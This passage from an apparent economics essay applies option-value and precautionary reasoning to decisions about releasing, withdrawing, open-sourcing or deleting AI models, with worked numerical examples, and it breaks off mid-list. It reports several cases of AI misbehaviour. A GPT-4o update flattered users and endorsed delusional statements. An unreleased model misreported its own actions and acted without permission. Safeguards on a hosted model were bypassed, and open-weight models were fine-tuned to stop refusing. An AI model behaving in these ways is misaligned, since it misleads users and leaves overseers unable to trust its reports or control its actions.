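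Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2020), in *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem*, drop the assumption that the firm knows the probabilities. The firm instead considers a set of possible probabilities and chooses the investment plan that is best under the worst of them. If the chance of harm in the release example could be anything from 10 to 30 per cent, the worst case is 30 per cent, where waiting is worth 7 and releasing now is worth −4. In the best case, 10 per cent, releasing now is worth 12 and waiting is worth 9. A developer that averages the two cases should wait if it gives the worst one a weight of more than about a fifth. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even if the developer doesn't know the exact odds and isn't extremely pessimistic, although the answer depends on the range it starts with.

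The rule also assumes that the option lasts. McDonald and Siegel showed that a constant risk of losing the opportunity acts like a higher discount rate. With a volatility of 20 per cent, a discount rate of 4 per cent and no trend in V, a 10 per cent yearly risk of loss lowers the threshold from 2I to about 1.5I. If the opportunity typically lasts only a year, the threshold is about 1.15I. A developer might lose its option if someone steals the weights or a rival publishes an equivalent model. It may still be worth waiting, but only for news that will arrive soon.

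*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, follows earlier work by Adner and Levinthal in treating a delay as an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a real decision at the end. It also finds that uncertainty can justify spending money on learning now, as well as waiting. Developers are probably most likely to fail the requirement of a real decision. A company that has promised its investors a release next quarter, and would go ahead whatever its tests found, has only postponed the release.

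## How the argument differs from risk aversion and the precautionary principle

The developer in the release example is risk-neutral but still does better by waiting. Its quasi-option value (QOV) is the difference between two expected values, neither of which includes any dislike of risk. Other people favour delay because they dislike gambling with large losses, or because they think regulators should act before the evidence is complete. People with these different reasons may agree on what to do today, but they will disagree when the facts change.

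### Two planners and three versions of the release

Suppose another planner faces the same choice but counts every loss double, so the possible loss of 60 counts as 120. This planner is risk-averse, since they would refuse an even chance of winning or losing 10. To them, releasing the model now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 120 = −8. Waiting to learn the truth is worth 8, the same as for the risk-neutral planner, because a planner who knows the truth never suffers the loss.

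| Version of the example | Risk-neutral planner | Planner who counts losses twice |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth, and release is permanent | Waits (8, against 4 for releasing now) | Waits (8, against −8 for releasing now) |
| Nobody learns anything | Releases now (4, against 0 for never) | Never releases (0, against −8 for releasing now) |
| The truth emerges after one period either way, and recall is perfect | Releases now (10, against 8 for waiting) | Waits (8, against 4 for releasing now) |

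In the bottom row, a planner can completely withdraw a harmful model one period after releasing it. In that case, releasing now brings 20 if the model is benign and −30 if it is harmful, which averages 10 for the risk-neutral planner and 4 for the planner who counts the loss twice.

In the top row both planners wait, so their decisions look the same. But the risk-neutral planner waits only because waiting is informative and release is permanent, and releases at once if either of these changes. The risk-averse planner holds back in every version. A useful question for anyone who supports a delay is therefore whether they would still hold back if nobody expected to learn anything, or if the developer could take the model back. If they would, their case depends on how heavily they weigh losses. That weighting may well be right, especially when the losses would fall on people who never agreed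 to the risk, but research cannot show that it is.

Risk aversion doesn't always favour keeping options open, either. In the forest example, clearing at once brings a certain 200, while waiting for the surveys brings 320 or 140 with equal odds. An authority that gave shortfalls below 200 three times the weight of gains would value waiting at 60 − 90, or 30 less than clearing, so it would clear the forest immediately. Clearing is irreversible but carries no risk here, so only an authority that can tolerate some risk will wait.

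### Weisbrod's option value

The older "option value", which depends on attitudes to risk, goes back to Burton Weisbrod in 1964. Graham-Tomasi explains that it arises when people are unsure about the future demand for a good or its future supply. It equals the largest sure payment a person would make for continued access, minus the expected value of that access.

Suppose that someone has 100, that a visit to a park would be worth another 100 to them, and that they have logarithmic utility, a common form of risk aversion in which each doubling of wealth adds the same utility. If there is an even chance that they will want to visit, access has an expected value of 50, but they would pay only about 38 to keep the park open, because they might be paying for nothing. Their option value is the difference, −12. If they are certain to want the visit but there is an even chance that the park will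 close, the expected value is still 50, but they would pay about 59 to prevent the closure, because the payment insures them against losing the visit. Their option value is +9.

A risk-neutral person would pay 50 in both cases, so their option value is zero. QOV is also zero in both cases, because nobody learns anything that could change a later decision.

### How much extinction risk to accept without learning

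Attitudes to risk matter enormously in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which asks how long society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In the simpler of its two models, each year of use raises consumption per person by a proportion g and brings a probability h of human extinction. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then keep the higher consumption for ever. Society should use the AI until

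v(c) = g/h, where v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c) · c]

Here c is consumption, u(c) is the utility from it and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more of it. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds g to consumption but carries a probability h of losing a life worth v, so the extra year is worthwhile if h × v is less than g.

Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000 per person. If g is 10 per cent and h is 1 per cent, society should continue until v reaches 10. Jones says these risk figures are made up to illustrate the trade-off.

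How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 per cent risk. If γ is 3, the risk is 2 per cent. But if h is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, g/h is 5, which is below today's v, so society should not use the AI at all for any of these values of γ.

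In the other model, society takes the whole extinction risk on the day it adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and mortality is 1 per cent a year. Jones calculates the largest one-time risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
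| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds so little in the lower rows because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With Jones's figures and γ = 2, a person today has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so even unlimited consumption would add only a sixth. This ceiling doesn't limit the gain from longer lives. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, a gain that Jones notes is "in the same units" as the extinction risk. A planner who cares more about the distant future should accept less risk if AI brings only wealth, but may accept far more if it also extends lives. In one of Jones's cases with very low discounting, the limit on acceptable extinction risk is above 90 per cent.

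The planner in these models learns nothing new and has no later decision to make. Suppose now that adopting the AI brings 10 per cent growth and carries a one-time extinction risk of either zero or 10 per cent, with equal odds. The average risk is 5 per cent, just above the limit for γ = 2, so a planner with that γ refuses if they will learn nothing more. If a short study could reveal the true risk, they should wait for it, and adopt the AI if the risk is zero. A planner with almost logarithmic utility would adopt the AI whether the risk was zero or 10 per cent, so the study is useless to them. Risk aversion therefore affects the value of learning, but a risk-neutral planner can also have good reason to wait. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, such a planner still adopts a transformative technology gradually.

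Jones accepts that delaying the AI may be best while safety work lowers the risk, and that the calculation applies once the risk can fall no further. Such a delay would mostly bring simple option value, as a delay to fix software flaws does. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* includes the decision to pause. The extension's original results contained a coding error. In the corrected code, published in August 2025, some pause is best under certain assumptions.

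### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle began to appear in international treaties in the mid-1980s. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. This is a weak version because it rules out one reason for inaction without requiring any particular action.

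The weak version of the precautionary principle is useful because uncertainty is a common excuse for inaction. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies to writers who think policymakers should ignore catastrophic AI risks because nobody can quantify them. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification with only rough estimates of the danger, and Tokson sees no reason to demand more precision for AI. But a regulator who accepts this still doesn't know how much prevention to require. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, call the principle "devoid of practical content", though they think its main message is clear. Because the principle calls for "cost-effective" measures, the regulator must still compare costs and benefits, which the uncertainty makes difficult.

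Under strong versions of the precautionary principle, whoever creates a potential risk has to show that it is acceptable, and regulators intervene even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. This has some appeal when the people who profit from a technology also know the most about it. Gollier and colleagues suggest that precaution may safeguard against opportunism by decision-makers whom society can't monitor well. An AI company that has spent months testing its own model may well be such a decision-maker.

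Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the principle because it leads "in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a regulator who must avoid all potential risks has no permissible choice. For example, publishing a model that finds software flaws may help attackers, but withholding it may leave defenders without a tool they need. In practice, people escape this paralysis by looking at only one of the risks. In the release example, a developer that has to rule out harm before it releases would wait even if the chance of harm were 1 per cent, when releasing now is worth 19.2 and waiting for the truth is worth 9.9.

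Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes narrower principles. Under one of them, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. This is very close to the reasoning behind QOV, in which a developer who waits gives up the first period's benefits to keep an option open.

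Deciding which harms count as irreversible is difficult. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. The word can also mean a loss of flexibility, as in option theory, or the loss of something unique. If a medical model is held back for a year, the deaths it would have prevented are irreversible in the ordinary sense. The calculation should count them as a harm of waiting, not as a loss of flexibility, because the model can still be released later. Calling a harm irreversible therefore does little to settle an argument about delay, since both sides can truthfully say that they want to prevent irreversible harm.

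Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst cases, even when no future options are at stake and no new information is expected. One reason for it is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, a mistake that a risk-neutral planner would also want to correct. The other is that regulators may have no probabilities to work with, and this reason is much harder to separate from a particular attitude to the unknown.

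### When the prospect of learning justifies caution today

Gollier and colleagues asked whether the precautionary principle follows from ordinary economic theory. In their model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has built up over two periods, as with carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Scientists learn about the toxicity after the first period. The question is whether people who expect better science should consume less today.

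Better science has two opposite effects on how much a risk-averse society consumes today, even if the build-up is reversible. People will be able to adapt their later consumption to the findings, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But their later exposure will also vary more, because they will consume much more after good news than after bad news. Economists call people prudent if they save more when their future becomes riskier, and prudent people respond to this extra variation by consuming less today.

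Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect dominates only if absolute prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion:

P > 2A, where A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″

Here v is the second-period utility function, and primes denote derivatives. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, then A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100. When γ is 2 or 3, the values that make Jones's planner so wary of extinction, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more today. So even if a society is very averse to risk, its risk aversion alone may not make the expectation of learning a reason to act early.

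If nobody can remove the toxic stock, there is also the effect that Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified, which in this model always favours restraint, in addition to these two. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative research cuts today's consumption from 10 to 4 if the build-up is reversible, and to below 2 if it is not. With logarithmic utility, learning matters only through irreversibility. With γ = 2, the two effects conflict, and a little more information can raise or lower consumption, depending on how much people already expect to learn.

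These are the most exact conditions yet given for linking precaution to learning, but they hold only for one standard family of utility functions, for small risks and for risks with two possible outcomes. Outside these cases, Gollier and colleagues show that there is always some risk for which better information has the opposite effect. The model also assumes that harm accumulates with use, so it fits the pace of AI development, where each advance may add to society's exposure, better than the decision to publish one set of weights. For a risk-neutral planner making that yes-or-no decision, neither of the conflicting effects arises, and only irreversibility remains. In later work on option value, Gollier and Treich find only a weak economic basis for the general intuition that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility, because effects like these can offset it.

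### When nobody can give probabilities

All of these calculations require a probability. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* considers cases where people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely they are, and mentions AI catastrophe as a possible example. Often people can put bounds on the probability, and then break-even analysis may be enough. A developer that knows only that the chance of harm is between 15 and 40 per cent should wait for a conclusive study, because the whole range lies above the 1/7 at which waiting becomes better. If the range is 1 to 99 per cent, break-even analysis can't settle the choice, because the range extends to both sides of 1/7.

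The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson recommends it for AI, arguing that AI's future is uncertain and that most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these three conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

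Sunstein objects that the rule is trivial when its conditions hold, because anyone would accept a tiny loss to avoid a possible catastrophe. He adds that the conditions seldom hold in real disputes. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate very large gains in money, health and safety. Jones's figures suggest that whether Rawls's condition holds depends on the kind of gain. When γ is 2 or more, people in rich countries come close to meeting it when the gain is extra consumption, but are far from meeting it when the gain is a longer life.

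Maximin also leaves out the value of learning. In the release example, waiting to learn whether the model is harmless and never releasing it have the same worst outcome, 0, so the rule gives no reason to prefer waiting. A developer could follow the rule and still discard a harmless model worth 10.

Basili (1998), in *Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty*, extends QOV to imprecise beliefs, represented by weights that, unlike probabilities, need not add up to 1. The paper calls the resulting option value "an uncertainty premium of preservation". In the release example, suppose a planner gives a weight of 0.7 to the model being benign and 0.1 to its being harmful, leaving 0.2 unassigned. The usual rule for a cautious planner adds the unassigned weight to the worse outcome of each action. Waiting and learning is then worth 7. Without learning, the planner would never release the model and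 would get 0, so the option value is 7. A planner who split the unassigned weight evenly would have a 20 per cent chance of harm and a QOV of 6, as in the original example.

Most of the premium in this example comes from learning, but the extra 1 comes from ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. With no learning, the ambiguity-averse planner never releases. With learning and perfect recall, they still wait, because they value waiting at 7 and immediate release at 5. In all three versions of the release, they make the same choice as the planner who counts losses twice. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, likewise treat irreversibility, prudence and ambiguity aversion as separate effects, any of which may support precaution. They also warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to justify protectionism.

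In a two-period model of irreversible choice, *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* finds that precaution applies more often when the decision-maker is moderately optimistic than at either extreme, so more pessimism does not always make the prospect of learning more important. Similarly, in the release example, the prospect of learning changes today's decision only in the band between 1/7 and 1/4. In the paper's model, precaution also applies more often when research is better at reducing uncertainty and when the same person decides in both periods. An official who expects to leave office before the results arrive has less reason to wait for them.

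## Which AI decisions can be undone

In the release example, a developer should release at once if it could fully withdraw a harmful model after one period, and wait if it could never withdraw it. Most decisions about AI fall in between. How reversible a decision is depends on whether anyone can undo the act, whether they can undo its effects, and how much time and money this takes. For example, a company may be able to shut off a chatbot within a day, but it can't change what the chatbot has already told people.

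### The price of changing one's mind

Abel and Eberly (1996), in *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, studied a firm that can buy machines at one price but sell them only at a lower one. The firm could undo any purchase at no cost if the prices were equal, and could not undo it at all if used machines were worthless. When the resale price is between these extremes, the firm should buy when an extra machine would earn more than some upper limit, sell when its last machine earns less than some lower limit, and otherwise do nothing. A firm between the two limits keeps machines that it would not buy today. Similarly, an AI company may keep running a model that it would not now launch, because withdrawing the model is costly.

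Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, applies this reasoning to AI companies. A company can patch its product, which is cheap and reversible, or make a change that costs more and is harder to reverse, such as moving to a new base model. The company in Buhai's model alternates between waiting and patching and occasionally makes the bigger change, much as AI companies seem to do. But it maximises its own value, so the model leaves out most of the harm to other people that makes some releases worrying.

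The release example can include that harm with one more number. Suppose that after one period the developer knows whether the model is harmful, and can then fully withdraw a harmful one with probability ρ. A harmful release costs 30 if withdrawal succeeds and 60 if it fails, so releasing now is worth

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × (60 − 30ρ) = 4 + 6ρ

Waiting to learn the truth is still worth 8, so it is better only if ρ is below 2/3. The formula is the same if withdrawal always succeeds but prevents only a share ρ of the later harm. If withdrawal might fail and would prevent only part of the harm, ρ is the chance of success multiplied by the share prevented. If a developer has a 90 per cent chance of withdrawing the model, and withdrawal would prevent 70 per cent of the later harm, ρ is 0.63 and the developer should wait.

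The ρ that justifies immediate release rises steeply with the chance of harm.

| Chance that the model is harmful | Releasing now is better if ρ is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | any ρ is enough |
| 15% | 11% |
| 18% | 48% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 22% | 82% |
| 30% | no ρ is high enough |

If the chance of harm is above 25 per cent, the first period alone has a negative expected value, so releasing now isn't justified even if withdrawal at the end of that period is certain.

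The cost and speed of withdrawal also matter. If withdrawal is certain but costly, releasing now is better than waiting only if withdrawal costs less than 10, the amount a benign model yields in one period. If withdrawal costs more than 30, the developer would leave a harmful model running, because withdrawing it would cost more than the harm prevented. If withdrawal is free but takes until the middle of the second period, releasing now is worth 7, less than waiting, so the developer should wait.

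### Models on the developer's own servers

A developer that hosts its own model can usually withdraw it quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

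Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes OpenAI's updated model as endorsing harmful and delusional statements. Restoring the old version did not undo the effects on anyone who had already acted on such replies, but it stopped further harm within days, so ρ is probably close to 1 for faults of this kind.

Governments can force a withdrawal too. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged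 more harmless coding requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that the episode ended more or less where it began.

Anthropic thought the withdrawal was a mistake, and argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that one narrow way around the safeguards was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but being able to recall models does create a risk of recalling them by mistake. Suppose harmful models are always withdrawn after one period, but a benign model released early may also be withdrawn for the second period because of a false alarm. If the chance of this is above one in four, releasing now is worth less than 8 and the developer should wait until it can show that the model is safe.

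### Dependence

A model becomes harder to withdraw as more people adopt it, even though nobody decides to make it so. After the June suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider how far they had built AI models into their tools and what they would need to do to keep operating. The suspension was a fairly easy case because Fable had been public for only three days and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Withdrawing a model that a bank or hospital had relied on for years would be much more disruptive.

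The retirement of older models shows some of the drawbacks of withdrawing an AI system. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retirements have downsides for users who value a particular model and for researchers who study it. Those users could at least move to a newer model. If a fault affected every model of a certain type, there might be no safe replacement, and people would lose most of the benefit they had come to rely on if the models were withdrawn.

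In the example, withdrawal might cost 2 in the first weeks and 40 a few years later, by which time nobody would attempt it. A developer should therefore use the cost of withdrawal when harm is likely to be discovered, which may be much higher than the cost at launch. Slow harms are the most worrying in this respect, because people become dependent while evidence is still accumulating.

### Copies that nobody can recall

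Releasing a model's weights openly is the clearest example of an irreversible decision that AI developers ordinarily make. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. People were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had found a serious fault in it, the company could have stopped distributing it, but had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

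Stopping distribution can still make a model much less accessible, as Casper and colleagues note, so the effective ρ is a little above zero. But in the example, stopping distribution would have to prevent two-thirds of the later harm to justify immediate release, and the people most likely to keep copies of a dangerous model include those who want it because it is dangerous.

Safeguards on published weights are also weak. A hosted model typically has separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, but anyone who runs their own copy can switch these off. Users can also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of text models, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images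 of child sexual abuse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally.

A more durable approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Even if filtering works, it only makes harm less likely and the release is no easier to reverse.

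The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that open-weight models need a different margin of safety, because developers lose most of their controls after releasing the weights. The release example gives a rough estimate of the difference. With perfect recall, a developer should release immediately if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent, but without recall the limit is about 14 per cent. The gap widens as the benefits and harms last longer, because only the limit without recall falls. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach that defers open release of models that can't yet be released safely.

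For many users, however, the permanence of open weights is an advantage. Because they have their own copies, a government order could not cut off their access overnight, as one did with Fable. Casper and colleagues also credit open weights with spreading power more widely and supporting independent research, including safety studies of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. A developer should count these among the benefits of release.

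### When similar models are already public

The main reply to concerns about open weights is that one more open model may change very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls open-weight releases irreversible, also describes an approach based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Withholding a model does not protect anyone from attackers who can get equally good help elsewhere.

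There is some evidence for the marginal-risk argument, which holds that releasing a model adds little risk when similar models are already public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks before publishing it. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, which supports the argument because their weights were already public. gpt-oss-120b also scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but this doesn't support the argument, because OpenAI could still monitor and withdraw the closed model. If anything, it makes the release look more dangerous, since it implies that OpenAI was making nearly its best abilities in this area public.

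Existing models reduce the added benefits of a new release as well as the added harms. If half of each would have occurred anyway, releasing now is worth 2 instead of 4 and waiting is worth 4 instead of 8, so waiting is still better. The argument for release works only if a larger share of the harm than of the benefit would have occurred anyway. If the benefits stay the same, the developer should release at once when more than a third of the harm would have occurred anyway. This may well be true of a model that is cheaper to run than its rivals but no better at anything dangerous.

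The marginal-risk argument is weaker when developers use it repeatedly. Each company may be right that its model is only slightly more capable than the last public one, yet ten such steps could add up to a large increase in risk, and nobody could reverse any of them. A developer that relies on the argument should therefore also consider whether its release will become the baseline for the next one.

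### Publishing a dangerous discovery

A scientific result is even harder to withdraw than a set of weights, because people can remember it. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

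Even this limited announcement revealed information that the companies can't take back. Anyone who reads it learns that the underlying mathematics has weaknesses and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share them. Attackers can use this to narrow their search, but everyone else now has a reason to change systems quickly, which was presumably the purpose of the announcement. The two companies moved their own deadline for changing over from several years away to the first half of 2027.

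Publishing the methods should do much less damage once most systems have changed over, so the delay has simple option value, like a delay to fix software flaws. But the companies may not be able to keep the secret for long. They acknowledged that other laboratories could make similar discoveries, and two companies had separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third could do so soon.

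Some findings are safe enough to publish at once. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publication could not be undone, but the possible harm was much smaller than it would have been for attacks on systems in use, and other cryptographers could learn from the results.

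### Models kept back and models deleted

A developer that decides not to release a model can usually release it later. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, explains that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI could still fix and release it, although its value would fall as newer models overtook it. Other restraints, such as moratoria and laws, may be much harder to lift.

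Holding back a model can be worthwhile even if the company could withdraw it within days. A model that acts for its users, and sometimes uses outside tools when this may be unsafe, can do things that no rollback will reverse, such as deleting files or sending messages. OpenAI also already had evidence of this fault. In the example, a developer who thinks harm is more likely than not does better to hold back, even if withdrawal is certain to work.

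Deleting a model's weights is irreversible because it removes the option of using the model again. A company could train another model on the same data, but that would be expensive and probably wouldn't reproduce the original. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" and described the step as small and low-cost.

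Anthropic's reasons for keeping the weights of old models include future research and the possibility, which it calls speculative, that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Opinions on that possibility may change a great deal as people learn more, and while the weights exist, people can still act on what they learn. Because storage is so cheap, keeping the weights can be justified without much confidence that anyone will need them. If storage costs 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will want the model back, keeping it is worthwhile if the model would then be worth more than 100.

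Stored weights could be stolen, and the company could not recall a stolen copy, just as it could not recall a published one. This hardly matters for most retired models, since newer ones are more capable. But if a company withheld a model because it was dangerous, the risk of theft could outweigh the value of keeping the weights, and deleting them might then be the more cautious choice.

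## Whether waiting or use produces the knowledge

In the release example, waiting is the better choice only because the developer finds out whether the model is harmful while holding it back. If the developer could find this out only through the model's use, it would learn nothing by waiting. QOV would be zero, and the developer should release the model at once, for an expected payoff of 4 instead of 2.

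Fisher and Hanemann distinguished "independent" learning, where information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, from "dependent" learning, where development itself produces the information. For a technology, the equivalents are learning by waiting, where information comes with time or research, and learning by use, where it comes only from developing or deploying the technology. Arrow and Fisher's 1974 result assumes learning by waiting. In 1984 Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, pointed out that if only development produces the information, the prospect of learning is a reason to develop at least a little.

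Fisher and Hanemann accepted this but thought such cases were less common. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing any of it, and in most of these decisions the main unknown is the value of what development would destroy. AI is different because much of the uncertainty concerns how society will change once people use it.

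### A model in which time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The old technology's quality, Q_O, grows at rate g_O, and the new technology's quality, Q_N, grows at a faster rate, g_N. A sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one.

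The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. After a disaster, sector i suffers damage of δ_i·Q_N a year for as long as it uses the new technology, so the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Each sector using the new technology when a disaster happens has a probability η of being unable to switch back. The planner is risk-neutral and discounts the future at rate ρ.

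Let μ be the planner's belief that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ, so a λ of 0.05 means an average wait of 20 years. As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more optimistic:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The belief falls faster when λ is high, because a disaster that was coming would probably have come by now. It hardly moves when the planner is already nearly certain either way. The number of sectors using the technology doesn't appear in the equation, so the planner learns purely by waiting.

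When damages are at least as large as the new technology's output, a sector should adopt it if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ_i − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. On the right, μλ is the chance that disaster strikes this year, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is a stuck sector's loss, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. This is close to Bernanke's rule because it compares what waiting gives up now with the chance and size of a mistake.

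In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the two technologies start equally good. The old one grows at 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it. The initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms. The formula gives the following path if no disaster occurs.

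| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Sectors that should use the technology if it grows at 2.6% | Sectors that should use it if it grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

The faster-growing technology should start earlier, in about year 9 instead of year 18, because it pulls ahead of the old one sooner. But after about year 22 it should be in fewer sectors, because of the ρ − g_N in the last term of the condition. At a 4 per cent discount rate, damage of 1 a year that grows at 2.6 per cent for ever has a present value of about 71. If it grows at 3.8 per cent, the present value is 500. Postponing the future benefits by a year also barely reduces their total value, because they grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them.

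This result depends heavily on whether damages grow as the technology improves. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman show that if damages stay fixed, faster growth calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker in both cases. The same reversal occurs for sectors where the damage is small compared with the technology's output. They think most of the feared harms from AI would grow with its capabilities, which seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation. But the 500-year figure also depends on the assumption that nobody ever frees a stuck sector or finds a way to limit the damage, and on a growth rate just below the discount rate. The argument for gradual adoption is therefore much more convincing than any particular number of years.

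Private firms would adopt the technology sooner than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, where each firm counts only the square root of the damage it does, the slower-growing technology would reach every sector after about 31 years instead of a little over 40. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or banning it from the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

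### When only use reveals the harm

In the slower-growth case, no sector uses the technology for 18 years, yet the planner's estimate of the probability of disaster falls from 20 to 9 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, instead assumes that people learn of harms only through adoption.

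In this model, a planner chooses what share x of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the AI is harmful, also does damage d. In the release example, b is 10 and d is 40, so a harmful AI yields −30 per unit. If the AI is harmful, the planner discovers this after the first period with probability x. Releasing a harmful AI to half of its potential users therefore gives an even chance of discovering the harm. If no harm appears after such a release, the planner's estimate of the chance that the AI is harmful falls from 20 to 11 per cent.

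Suppose that nobody can reverse adoption. If the planner releases the model to a share x now, and to everyone later unless harm appears, the expected value has four parts:

- The first period brings 2x.
- If the model is benign, full use in the second period brings 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- If it is harmful and nobody has noticed, full use costs 0.2 × (1 − x) × 30 = 6(1 − x).
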